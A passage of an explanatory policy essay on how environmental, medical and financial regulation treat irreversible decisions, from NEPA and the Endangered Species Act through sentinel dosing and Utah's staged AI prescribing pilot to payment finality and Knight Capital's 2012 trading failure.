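Congress passed a further change on 1 December 2026, when the House approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 249 votes to 176 (KBFT, *Roll Call*, 2026). Two days later, the bill was awaiting the president's signature (Sweeney, *House Passes Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, 2026). Jones (2026), in *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*, describes shorter timelines for reviews under NEPA and the Endangered Species Act, and critics' fears of narrower access to courts. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, warned that opponents of a project would have only 150 days to sue (Inquisitr, *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill*, 2026). Such a deadline would suit a dispute over a lease that plainly gives away the power to refuse, but it would work less well for a staged project because the importance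 of the first approval may not be clear until later.

### Duties to refrain

The Endangered Species Act goes further than NEPA because it can forbid a commitment. In Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill (1978), a real case much like the dam example in the table, the Supreme Court halted the nearly finished Tellico Dam to protect a small fish, the snail darter, although Congress had already spent more than $100 million on the dam. Congress exempted the dam from the Act the following year, and the Tennessee Valley Authority completed it.

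Congress also amended the Act in 1978 to catch such conflicts earlier. An agency whose project may affect a protected species has to consult the government's wildlife experts. During that consultation, section 7(d) prohibits the agency and any company seeking its permission from making an "irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources" that would rule out a reasonable alternative less harmful to the species. The agency can still commission surveys or design work. It can even spend money it won't get back, as long as those alternatives stay open.

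This bar is narrower than a ban on irreversible acts, and more practical. It covers only steps that would close off a choice the consultation might recommend, so ordinary sunk costs don't count. It lasts only until the agency has met its consultation duties. After that, a separate provision requires the agency to ensure that its action is not likely to jeopardise the survival of the species.

In Natural Resources Defense Council v. Houston (1998), the Ninth Circuit found that the government had violated section 7(d) by renewing long-term water contracts before consultation was complete, because the contracts ruled out giving some of the water to fish. In Conner v. Burford, the court held that section 7(d) does not allow an agency to consult one stage at a time. The wildlife experts had to assess drilling and production before the government sold the leases, even if it promised to make no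 irreversible commitment in the meantime.

NEPA's 1978 regulations similarly barred anyone from taking a step that would harm the environment or limit the choice of reasonable alternatives before the agency had reached its final decision. That rule was rescinded with the rest of the council's regulations, so whether a similar bar applies now depends on the agency's own procedures.

Courts can also order a pause. A preliminary injunction halts a project while a lawsuit continues. To get one, opponents must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without it, that the balance of hardships favours them and that an injunction would serve the public interest. The Supreme Court set out this test in Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), a dispute over naval sonar and marine mammals. It rejected the Ninth Circuit's standard, which required only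 a possibility of irreparable harm, as too lenient. It also found that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any such harm, so opponents must show likely irreparable harm but can still be refused an injunction when they do.

Requiring that harm be "likely" is awkward in NEPA cases, because opponents need evidence of the harm to stop a project, and their complaint is often that nobody has properly studied it. In Sierra Club v. Marsh (1989), a case about a cargo port in Maine, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, treated the added risk of a bad decision as a harm in itself. He reasoned that officials become more committed to a project with every step, and are less likely to abandon a half-built port than an unbuilt one, whatever a later study shows. Sunstein cites the case as a special precautionary principle for injunctions. The case has had less force since Monsanto v. Geertson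 Seed Farms (2010), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a NEPA violation creates no presumption in favour of an injunction.

Irreversibility can also justify acting sooner. Sunstein mentions a US law that lets officials spend federal money on natural resources without the usual planning if they must act to avoid an irreversible loss. An oversight trigger that always added a step would delay this kind of emergency work.

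### Reversibility in European law

The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment treats reversibility as one of several features of an impact. Some projects, such as large power stations and motorways, always need an assessment. For a longer list of other projects, national authorities decide case by case or by thresholds whether one is needed. They must consider an impact's size, probability, duration and reversibility, among other features listed in an annex. The directive does not weight these features, so an authority may conclude that a project with a small permanent impact needs no assessment but one with a large temporary impact does.

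Assessment must come before consent, and the authority must take the results into account, but it can still approve the project. For protected nature sites, a separate EU law imposes something closer to a duty to refrain. Authorities may normally approve a project only once they are certain it won't harm the site's integrity, with an exception for overriding public interests.

In Wells, a 2004 case about an English quarry, the European Court of Justice held that when consent comes in several stages, the authority must assess effects at the main decision, which sets the limits for later ones. It may leave to a later stage only effects that it could not have identified earlier. The result is close to Peterson. In Commission v Ireland (1999), the same court objected to thresholds based on size alone for activities such as peat extraction and forestry, because small projects in a fragile place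 could do serious damage and developers could avoid assessment by splitting a large project into several small ones.

### Turning Principle 15 into a decision

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". Principle 15 only rules out one argument for inaction, whereas NEPA specifies what an agency must publish for a particular project.

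*Implementing the Precautionary Principle* (Geistfeld, 2001) criticises the principle for that reason. The principle doesn't specify how a regulator should allow for uncertainty, or what goal the cost-effective measures should serve. A government that already aims for efficient regulation would act under uncertainty anyway, so the principle might add nothing. It also has limits as a legal defence. The World Trade Organization's appeals body ruled that the EU could not justify its ban on hormone-treated beef by invoking precaution alone, and needed a scientific basis for thinking that the beef threatened health.

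Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, suggests a rule for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. The decision-maker identifies the worst and best outcomes plausible enough to consider, chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 for the worst one, and picks the option with the highest value of

α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome

The company in the earlier worked example can earn 10 by deploying a system today and will then gain 40 or lose 60. If it deploys permanently, its best total is 50 and its worst is −50. If it waits, and deploys only on good news, its best is 40 and its worst is 0. Waiting is better whenever α is above one sixth, so even a rather optimistic regulator would wait. If today's payoff is 35 instead of 10, waiting is better only when α is above seven twelfths. The rule uses no probabilities, but someone still has to choose α and decide which scenarios are plausible. Farber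 regards this as an advantage, because it leaves the value judgement to officials and keeps it out of the technical analysis.

That would also address a gap in disclosure, since an agency that reports only what it can measure may leave out the worst irreversible harms. Farber notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its impact statements because it couldn't quantify the risk.

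### Does review change decisions, and how long does it take?

The delays caused by environmental review are better documented than its benefits. In 2020 the White House council found that 1,276 impact statements from 2010 to 2018 took four and a half years on average. The 2023 amendments set a two-year deadline, which an agency can extend, and a limit of 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects. Since July 2025, a sponsor who pays 125% of the review's expected cost can get the statement within a year.

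Lawsuits take more time. The House Natural Resources Committee (2024), in a memo arguing for reform, put the average time to resolve litigation over impact statements at 4.2 years. The figure matches the one in a 2024 study by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, which counted from the publication of the review and looked only at cases that reached an appeals court. Agencies won about 80% of those cases. Few projects face such long delays, though those that do include many of the largest. The council once estimated that fewer than 1% of NEPA reviews are full impact statements and that about 95% are categorical exclusions, which cover types of action that normally have no significant effect.

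Researchers have found it harder to show what the delay achieves. Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, found that impact statements influenced decisions, mainly because they brought environmental specialists into the agencies and because outside groups that could sue gave those specialists some leverage. A 2004 review of international research by Cashmore and colleagues concluded that assessment usually has only a modest effect on whether a project goes ahead, and more often changes its design. Both findings may understate the effect, since nobody counts the projects that sponsors abandon or redesign before they apply.

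If Taylor was right about leverage, the recent procedural changes matter more than they seem to. An agency still has to write the statement, but courts now defer to it more, and opponents may soon have less time to sue. None of this evidence isolates the effect of the duty to list irreversible commitments. An agency can satisfy that duty with a short paragraph, which alone probably doesn't change many decisions. The leasing cases, by contrast, gave agencies a reason to add clauses that preserved their power to refuse.

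### Does international law already require precaution about AI?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment. They combine it with the human right to life, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Uncertainty about the danger would therefore not excuse a failure to regulate. Irreversibility is central to the argument because people who lost control of a hostile system far more capable than themselves could not correct the mistake, so "we may have only one shot at getting this right".

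The first step is the most contestable. Druzin and colleagues concede that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. In the hormones case, the trade body declined to decide whether precaution had become a general rule of international law. In its 2010 ruling on pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach might help to interpret a treaty, but not that it shifted the burden of proof. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, a specialised chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea was more favourable and saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law.

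The threshold of evidence is another difficulty. Druzin and colleagues place extinction from AI among the risks whose existence scientists dispute. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could this century cause a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war. Such expert opinion is a good reason to investigate, but it may not be the scientific basis that the trade body required of the EU.

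Even if the duty exists, it is unclear what would satisfy it. Principle 15 refers to cost-effective measures without naming any, and a duty to regulate could mean a licensing system, a pause or a reporting rule. The right to life could also support arguments against such measures, since delay can cause deaths. The duty would be hard to enforce, because China has signed but not ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, and neither China nor the United States accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

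International law supports a duty to assess more firmly than a duty to regulate. In the pulp mills case, the court held that a state must carry out an environmental impact assessment before allowing an industrial activity that may do significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. Applying that duty to AI systems would be a large step, but a smaller one than deriving a duty to regulate from Principle 15.

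## How does medicine act on irreversibility?

Environmental law mostly deals with a small number of large commitments, but doctors change people's bodies permanently every day. A rule that delayed every irreversible act for review would delay most surgery. Medical regulators therefore use permanence more selectively, to help decide how strictly to check a product, which injuries a company must report, when a patient has to wait, and how many people should try a new drug at once.

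### Why doctors may do what they cannot undo

Removing an inflamed appendix is irreversible, but leaving it in may be just as final, because a burst appendix can kill. When the harm from an untreated disease is irreversible, waiting doesn't keep the patient's options open.

After more than a century of such operations, a surgeon can also tell the patient roughly how often they go wrong, and postponing this one would add almost nothing to that knowledge. Except in some emergencies, the patient, who would live with the loss, hears the risks and decides whether to accept them.

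Doctors often delay treatment when they can learn more about the individual patient by waiting. Many early prostate cancers grow so slowly that they never cause harm, while removing the prostate can leave a man permanently incontinent or impotent. In ProtecT, a British trial, researchers assigned 1,643 men to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. After 15 years, 2% to 3% of each group had died of the cancer, and almost 40% of the monitored men had avoided both surgery and radiotherapy. However, the cancer spread in 9.4% of the monitored men, compared with about 5% of the others.

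Medicine's strictest rules tend to apply where consent is doubtful or where nobody knows how often a treatment goes wrong. Publishing the weights of a new AI model usually has both problems, because the people the model might harm have not agreed to the release and nobody has figures from thousands of similar releases.

### Rule 11: classifying software by its worst error

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into four classes, from I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to III (high risk). The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2025) would keep these classes but change which devices belong to each. The maker of an ordinary class I device can declare for itself that the device meets the rules. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a government, has to check the device. It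 examines the technical files of representative devices in classes IIa and IIb, and of every device in class III.

Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software whose output doctors use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration of someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause "death or an irreversible deterioration of a person's state of health".

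The class of a program that analyses photographs of skin depends on the use its maker declares, so the same code could belong in any of three classes. If the maker sells it for grading acne, so that a doctor can choose a cream, a wrong answer means a few weeks of poor treatment, and the program belongs in class IIa. If the maker sells it for choosing which moles a surgeon should cut out, an error can lead to needless surgery, so it belongs in class IIb. If doctors are to use it to rule out melanoma, a skin cancer that can spread and kill, it belongs in class III.

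Rule 11 therefore makes irreversibility the boundary between the top two classes. It sets no minimum size for an irreversible deterioration, so a literal reading would put a program in class III for risking a small permanent scar. It also requires only that a decision "may cause" the harm, without specifying how likely the harm must be. However, companies complain more about the lowest class, class I. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that virtually no medical software falls into it under the current wording.

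In December 2025 the Commission proposed a new version, in which software starts in class I and moves up according to two things: how grave the patient's situation is, and what the software's output does. The categories resemble those in a 2014 framework by an international group of device regulators. On a natural reading, the proposal works like this:

| What the output does | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
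| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the diagnosis or treatment itself | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives clinical management | IIb | IIa | I or IIa |
| Informs clinical management | IIa | IIa | I or IIa |

A situation is critical if it carries a risk of death or irreversible deterioration, as suspected melanoma presumably does. A program that diagnoses melanoma would stay in class III. One that only sorted patients so that specialists saw the most suspicious cases first would probably be driving clinical management and fall to class IIb. One that only measured how much a mole had grown would inform the doctor and fall to class IIa. Under the current rule, all three could be in class III, because doctors would use their output in decisions that might let a cancer spread.

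The new distinction makes sense if a doctor actually checks the output. But a clinic that trusts the sorting program may leave the patient it ranks last waiting for months, and a cancer the program missed would then spread just as it would if the program had made the diagnosis.

The bottom right of the table explains why commentators disagree about what the reform would achieve. The proposal puts software for a "non-serious situation" in class IIa but doesn't make clear whether this includes software that only drives or informs clinical management. Baker McKenzie (2025) lists software among the devices that would move to lower classes, and those moved to class I would no longer need assessment by a notified body. *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, a commentary in the Solicitors Journal, predicts that almost all medical software would remain in at least class IIa.

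The current Rule 11 still applied in early December 2026. EU health ministers had agreed on a common position on the wider reform (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*), and the European Parliament's health committee had approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The full Parliament was due to vote in December (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a single text. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, some of which are notified bodies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the ministers' version would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks.

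### What counts as a permanent injury

Rule 11 applies before anyone uses the software. In the United States, permanence also determines which injuries companies and hospitals have to report afterwards. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices, defines a "serious injury" in section 803.3 of title 21 of the federal regulations. An injury or illness is serious if it

- is life-threatening,
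- results in permanent impairment of a body function or permanent damage to a body structure, or
- needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent such impairment or damage.

"Permanent" means irreversible, "excluding trivial impairment or damage". A faint scar from a badly designed plaster is irreversible, for example, but nobody has to report it because the harm is trivial. The Rio Declaration and Rule 11 do not exclude trivial irreversible harm.

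The definition also covers permanent harm that doctors averted. Suppose a surgical stapler misfires and a surgeon has to operate again at once to save part of the patient's bowel. The patient recovers completely, but the hospital still has to report the injury because only the second operation prevented permanent damage. If the definition counted only permanent outcomes, hospitals with skilled surgeons would report fewer faulty staplers, and the same kind of stapler might injure patients elsewhere.

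Reporting requires only that the device "may have been a factor", not proof that it was to blame. The cause can be a fault in the device, a mistake by the user or a misleading label. Companies must also report malfunctions that injured nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report, or five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires an importer to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA and send the manufacturer a copy. The reports mainly protect later patients, because they can lead the FDA to issue a warning or the manufacturer to recall the device.

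Short deadlines also mean that people often report an injury before they know whether it is permanent. A numb hand, for example, may recover in a year or never. The definition doesn't say how long an impairment has to last or how much treatment a patient must try first, so it relies on a medical judgement about what will probably happen. This works tolerably well because doctors have seen many such injuries, but it would work less well for a new kind of harm.

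### A 30-day wait for sterilisation

Medicine usually accepts a permanent choice when the patient consents freely. The US rule on sterilisation dates from a time when many patients had not consented freely. In 1973 a federally funded family-planning programme in Montgomery, Alabama, had two Black sisters sterilised, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were 14 and 12. Their mother could not read and had signed the consent form with an X. In the lawsuit that followed, a federal judge found that an unknown number of poor people had agreed to sterilisation under threat of losing their welfare benefits.

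The government responded by requiring a 72-hour wait between consent and surgery, which it lengthened to 30 days in 1978, according to *When Safeguards Hinder Access*. The rule covers operations the federal government helps pay for, mainly through Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The patient must be at least 21 and sign a standard form, which is valid from 30 to 180 days after signing. After a premature birth or in emergency abdominal surgery, the wait can be as short as 72 hours.

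The 30-day wait before sterilisation differs from the delays economists recommend, because nobody learns anything new about the operation during it. It gives the patient time away from anyone who might be pressing her, and shows whether she still wants the operation a month later. The worry about regret is reasonable. In the US Collaborative Review of Sterilization, which followed women for up to 14 years, about 20% of those sterilised at age 30 or younger later expressed regret, compared with 6% of older women. But a 30-day wait is unlikely to catch regret that builds up over years, perhaps after a new marriage.

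The wait blocks operations that women want. The easiest time to operate is just after a birth, when the patient is already in hospital. A woman who gives birth at 40 weeks must have signed the form between about week 14 and week 36 of the pregnancy. If she decides later, or the hospital can't find the form, she has to come back at least six weeks after the birth for a separate operation, usually with another anaesthetic.

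Many women never get it. The Well News' *Obstetricians Call for Shortening ‘Discriminatory’ Postpartum Sterilization Waiting Period* describes a study of publicly insured women in which 56% of requests for sterilisation straight after birth went unfulfilled. Problems with Medicaid's consent requirements were the reason given in more than two thirds of those cases. In a study of 334 women reported by The Hospitalist, just over half of those who asked for the operation received it. The paperwork was again a barrier, and Medicaid cover for the operation typically ended 60 days after the birth. (Most states have since extended it to a year.)

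An unfulfilled request for sterilization can also have permanent results. Researchers in San Antonio, Texas, found that almost half of the women whose requests went unfulfilled were pregnant again within a year. By one national estimate, more than 62,000 requests go unfulfilled each year, leading to about 19,000 unintended births and 10,000 abortions.

Medicaid's waiting period for sterilisation doesn't follow irreversibility consistently either. A woman with private insurance can choose sterilisation and have it on the same day, though her operation is just as permanent. The rule treats Medicaid patients differently because officials and doctors used to coerce women who depended on public money. It uses Medicaid as a proxy for the risk of coercion, and nobody checks whether a particular patient is under pressure. This may have been the best protection available in the 1970s. Today it mostly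 delays women who know what they want, although it is unclear how much coercion there would be without it.

Reformers have tried to keep the protection while shortening or avoiding the delay. *Re-Evaluating the Medicaid Sterilization Consent Process* (2025) calls for changes to the consent form. *Medicaid policy change and the association between insurance and postpartum permanent contraception* (Dotson, Pleasants and colleagues, 2025) explains that in July 2020 West Virginia became the first state to use its own funds to pay for sterilizations that do not meet the federal waiting requirement. It could do so because the requirement is only a condition of federal funding and does not restrict how states spend their own money.

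### One person first

Patients can consent to a known risk, but the first people to take a new drug consent before anyone knows how often it harms people. Researchers therefore limit how many of them are exposed at once, and they became more careful about this after a trial in London in March 2006.

TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulates certain immune cells, and animal tests had shown no toxic effects. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes the trial. Starting at 8 a.m., staff gave eight healthy young men infusions ten minutes apart, six of the drug and two of a placebo. The first serious symptom was a severe headache, which began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. Most of the other men had therefore had their infusions before the first could have reported a headache.

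All six men who received the drug had a cytokine storm, an extreme immune reaction that damages the body's organs. Within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. All survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days. One lost fingers and toes, according to NIBSC, the UK institute that tested the drug afterwards.

Britain's drug regulator found that the staff had followed the approved plan and given the correct dose, and that the drug was not contaminated (BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*). It did not comment on whether they should have treated one volunteer at a time. An expert group led by Gordon Duff, a British professor, said in its final report in December 2006 that they should have, with a period of observation between volunteers (Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy*, 2007). The European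 drug regulator adopted similar advice in 2007 for the first human trials of high-risk medicines, and extended the practice, now known as sentinel dosing, in 2017.

Leaving a day between volunteers would have added less than a week to the TGN1412 trial and probably spared five of the six men. How much the precaution helps depends on how common the reaction is. Suppose the six men take the drug, and staff stop as soon as anyone reacts badly:

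| Share of people who react | Expected injuries, all dosed together | Expected injuries, one at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 6 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.47 |

Dosing one person at a time works best against a reaction that almost everyone has. If only one person in ten reacts, the trial will probably end without anyone noticing the danger. Similarly, in Gans's model of AI adoption, a small pilot usually fails to reveal a harm.

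Staff must also react quickly when a volunteer falls ill. In a French trial in 2016, volunteers took the drug BIA 10-2474 every day. One fell ill on the fifth day, and staff gave the others another dose the next morning, before understanding how ill he was. He died, and several of the others suffered neurological damage. So a trial needs a rule for stopping as well as a gap between doses.

Staging is useful only for what earlier tests can't reveal. After the London trial, scientists reproduced the reaction in human cells, but only when they fixed the drug to a surface, as would happen inside organs (Science|Business, *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*). Laboratories can now screen similar drugs this way before any volunteer takes them. Duff's group also advised extra caution when a high-risk drug is first given to a distinct new population, whose members may react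 differently from the first volunteers (Applied Clinical Trials).

### Watching for 15 years

Some harms take longer to appear than any reasonable gap between treating one patient and the next. Certain gene therapies permanently insert DNA into a patient's cells. If the new DNA lands beside a gene that controls cell growth, it can cause cancer years later. In a French trial that began in 1999, gene therapy gave working immune systems to boys born without them, but several developed leukaemia, most about three years after treatment.

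The FDA recommends following patients for up to 15 years after therapies that insert DNA into the genome or edit it. Doctors examine them at least once a year for the first five years, and after that the company contacts them yearly, for instance by phone. For therapies that use adeno-associated viruses, which rarely insert their DNA into the genome, the FDA recommends up to five years of follow-up.

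Follow-up can help the patient even though it doesn't make the treatment reversible, because doctors who find leukaemia early have a better chance of treating it. It also provides the missing base rates for later patients. The company has to pay for follow-up and stay in touch with people who move house or lose interest, but it may itself go bankrupt. TeGenero, the company behind TGN1412, filed for insolvency four months after its trial.

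### Utah's AI prescriptions for acne

A pilot in Utah uses staged exposure for software. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began letting its AI system write first prescriptions for acne. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the system can then prescribe a treatment without a doctor's visit.

Utah and the company first limited what the system may do. It handles only mild to moderate acne, and severe or complex cases go to a human doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). It can choose only from a short list of drugs applied to the skin, and the company's clinicians take over if a patient needs anything else (KSL, *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). That limit excludes isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. If a cream irritates the skin, the patient can usually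 stop using it.

Human review then loosens in stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out:

| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors | Minimum length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
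| 3 | After that | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every side effect or case the system refers to a clinician | Rest of the pilot |

To move up a stage, the system has to agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state has to approve in writing.

Stage 2 is safe only because the drugs are mild. A doctor who finds a wrong prescription a week later can tell the patient to stop, and the skin will probably recover. If the first dose could do permanent damage, a weekly review would protect only later patients. The 95% target is also reasonable for acne cream, but it would be far too low for a drug that could disable someone if wrongly prescribed.

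Meeting the target of no serious adverse events also wouldn't rule out rare harm. If a treatment permanently injured one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing no injuries among 500 patients. Nolla tested its system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which is better evidence of how often it picks the wrong drug. But those tests can't show how real patients will behave, such as whether they will mention a pregnancy.

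The state's contract with the company adds safeguards that don't depend on spotting errors early. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the permission to twelve months and bars the company from using it for services outside its approved proposal. The company's terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs, so an injured patient can still seek compensation.

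Doctors had objected to an earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) notes that doctors were to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, so a good record with one class would not exempt the next. In April, Utah's medical licensing board still urged the state to suspend the pilot (Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, called the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook". He thinks AI prescribing systems should meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, though he does not oppose AI prescribing as such. The state involved members of the licensing board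 in designing the acne pilot.

The limits on the acne pilot may not last. Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is considering adding birth control. Combined birth control pills cause a dangerous blood clot in fewer than one user in 1,000 a year, so there would probably be none in a stage with 500 patients. That figure comes from decades of use, but doctors don't know how often an AI system would prescribe the pill to a woman whose medical history makes a clot much more likely.

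## How does financial regulation act on irreversibility?

Financial law deliberately makes many transactions irreversible, because people who receive money need to be able to rely on it. The legal moment at which a payment or transfer becomes irrevocable is called finality. Lawmakers can decide when that moment comes, whereas removing an appendix is permanent regardless of the law. Because regulators know when finality occurs, they can require checks just before it. In a few cases they postpone it to give people time to change their minds.

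### Why payments have to become final

At 3.30 p.m. on 26 June 1974, when it was still morning in New York, the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, which had lost heavily on foreign exchange. It was only the country's 35th biggest bank, according to Norman (2015), in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt Bank*. Banks that had agreed to swap marks for dollars with Herstatt had already paid the marks. Herstatt's New York bank then stopped sending out Herstatt's dollars, so those banks did not receive what they were owed.

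New York tried to solve the problem by making payments easier to recall. From 1 July the city's clearing house let banks recall an international payment until the morning of the next business day. At first banks recalled only two or three payments a day, but every recipient had to wait overnight to be sure of its money. Some Swiss banks began sending payments to London that they could recall if the matching dollars failed to arrive, and London's clearing banks refused them. By mid-July Schroders, a London bank, needed half a day to raise six-month deposits that had previously taken five minutes. The recall rule was not the only cause, because Herstatt's failure had also frightened lenders, but London's clearing banks thought the rule harmful enough to ask New York to drop it.

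Reversing one payment can disrupt others. Suppose Bank B is due to receive 100 from Bank A today and to pay 95 to Bank C. If A fails and its liquidator cancels the 100, B has to find 95 by the evening. If it can't, C is left short of money too, although C never dealt with A.

Some European insolvency laws had treated a bankruptcy as starting at midnight before the court's decision, which could void payments made that morning. The European Union's *Directive 98/26/EC* (1998) rules out such backdating for the payment and securities systems it covers. If a transfer order enters the system before insolvency proceedings open, it binds everyone, including the liquidator. After a moment fixed by the system's rules, nobody can revoke it.

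Those rules can differ between systems. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would harmonise how systems determine the moment of finality, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted proposal for a regulation on settlement finality*. BILL's *Banks and financial markets* reports that the European Parliament was still preparing its position in June 2026.

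The international standard is Principle 8 of the CPMI-IOSCO principles, which central banks and securities regulators issued in 2012. A payment system must define when settlement is final and complete it by the end of the day it is due, preferably sooner. It must also set a cut-off after which a bank can't withdraw an unsettled order, so a bank can be committed to a payment before the payment is final.

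Even when a payment is final, a court can order the recipient to pay back an equal sum after a fraud or a mistake. The repayment is a new payment, and it doesn't disturb third parties who relied on the first one.

Regulators and banks eventually dealt with Herstatt's problem by linking the two halves of a currency trade, so that neither payment becomes final unless both do. CLS, a bank set up for this purpose, has offered the service since 2002. *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (2026), an article from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that such systems handled 36% of the roughly $14 trillion in currency obligations that dealers settled on an average day in April 2025. Another 54% had partial protection. The remaining 10%, more than $1.4 trillion a day, had none, although a quarter of that was eligible for a linked system.

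### Checks just before a trade

Trading firms face a similar point of commitment. A firm can cancel an order that is still waiting on an exchange, but once someone accepts it, the firm can usually get out of the position only by making the opposite trade at whatever price the market then offers. Regulators therefore concentrate on the orders.

In the United States, brokers with direct access to an exchange must follow the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls that reject an order if it

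- would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit,
- has an inappropriate price or size, or
- appears to duplicate another order.

The broker must generally keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't switch them off. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets more specific rules for firms that trade by algorithm. A firm must limit the price, value and volume of orders, and have a throttle that counts how many times an algorithm has repeated a strategy. After a preset number of repetitions, the trading system shuts off automatically until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm's monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.

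The firm must also have a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, calls this essential. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a firm that is technically unable to delete its own orders can ask the exchange to delete them. The kill function doesn't undo completed trades, so its value depends on how quickly someone uses it.

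A limit that a trader can click past is much weaker than one that blocks the order. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and instead created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it. For the rest, they showed a pop-up with 711 warnings, only the first 18 lines of which were visible, and the trader overrode it. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the firm £61.6 million.

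### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, is the best-known example of what these controls are for. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its 2012 failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a program called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's large order into small ones and used a counter to stop sending them once the large order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of its software without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

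In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. Starting on 27 July, a technician copied the code to Knight's servers in stages but missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

On 1 August the new programme began. From about 8.01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9.30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which had lost its counter and so kept sending orders.

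Staff tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then it had made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of those positions cost more than $460 million.

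The unwanted trades accumulated in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could stop orders. At the average rate, the account would have passed the limit in about one second. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them.

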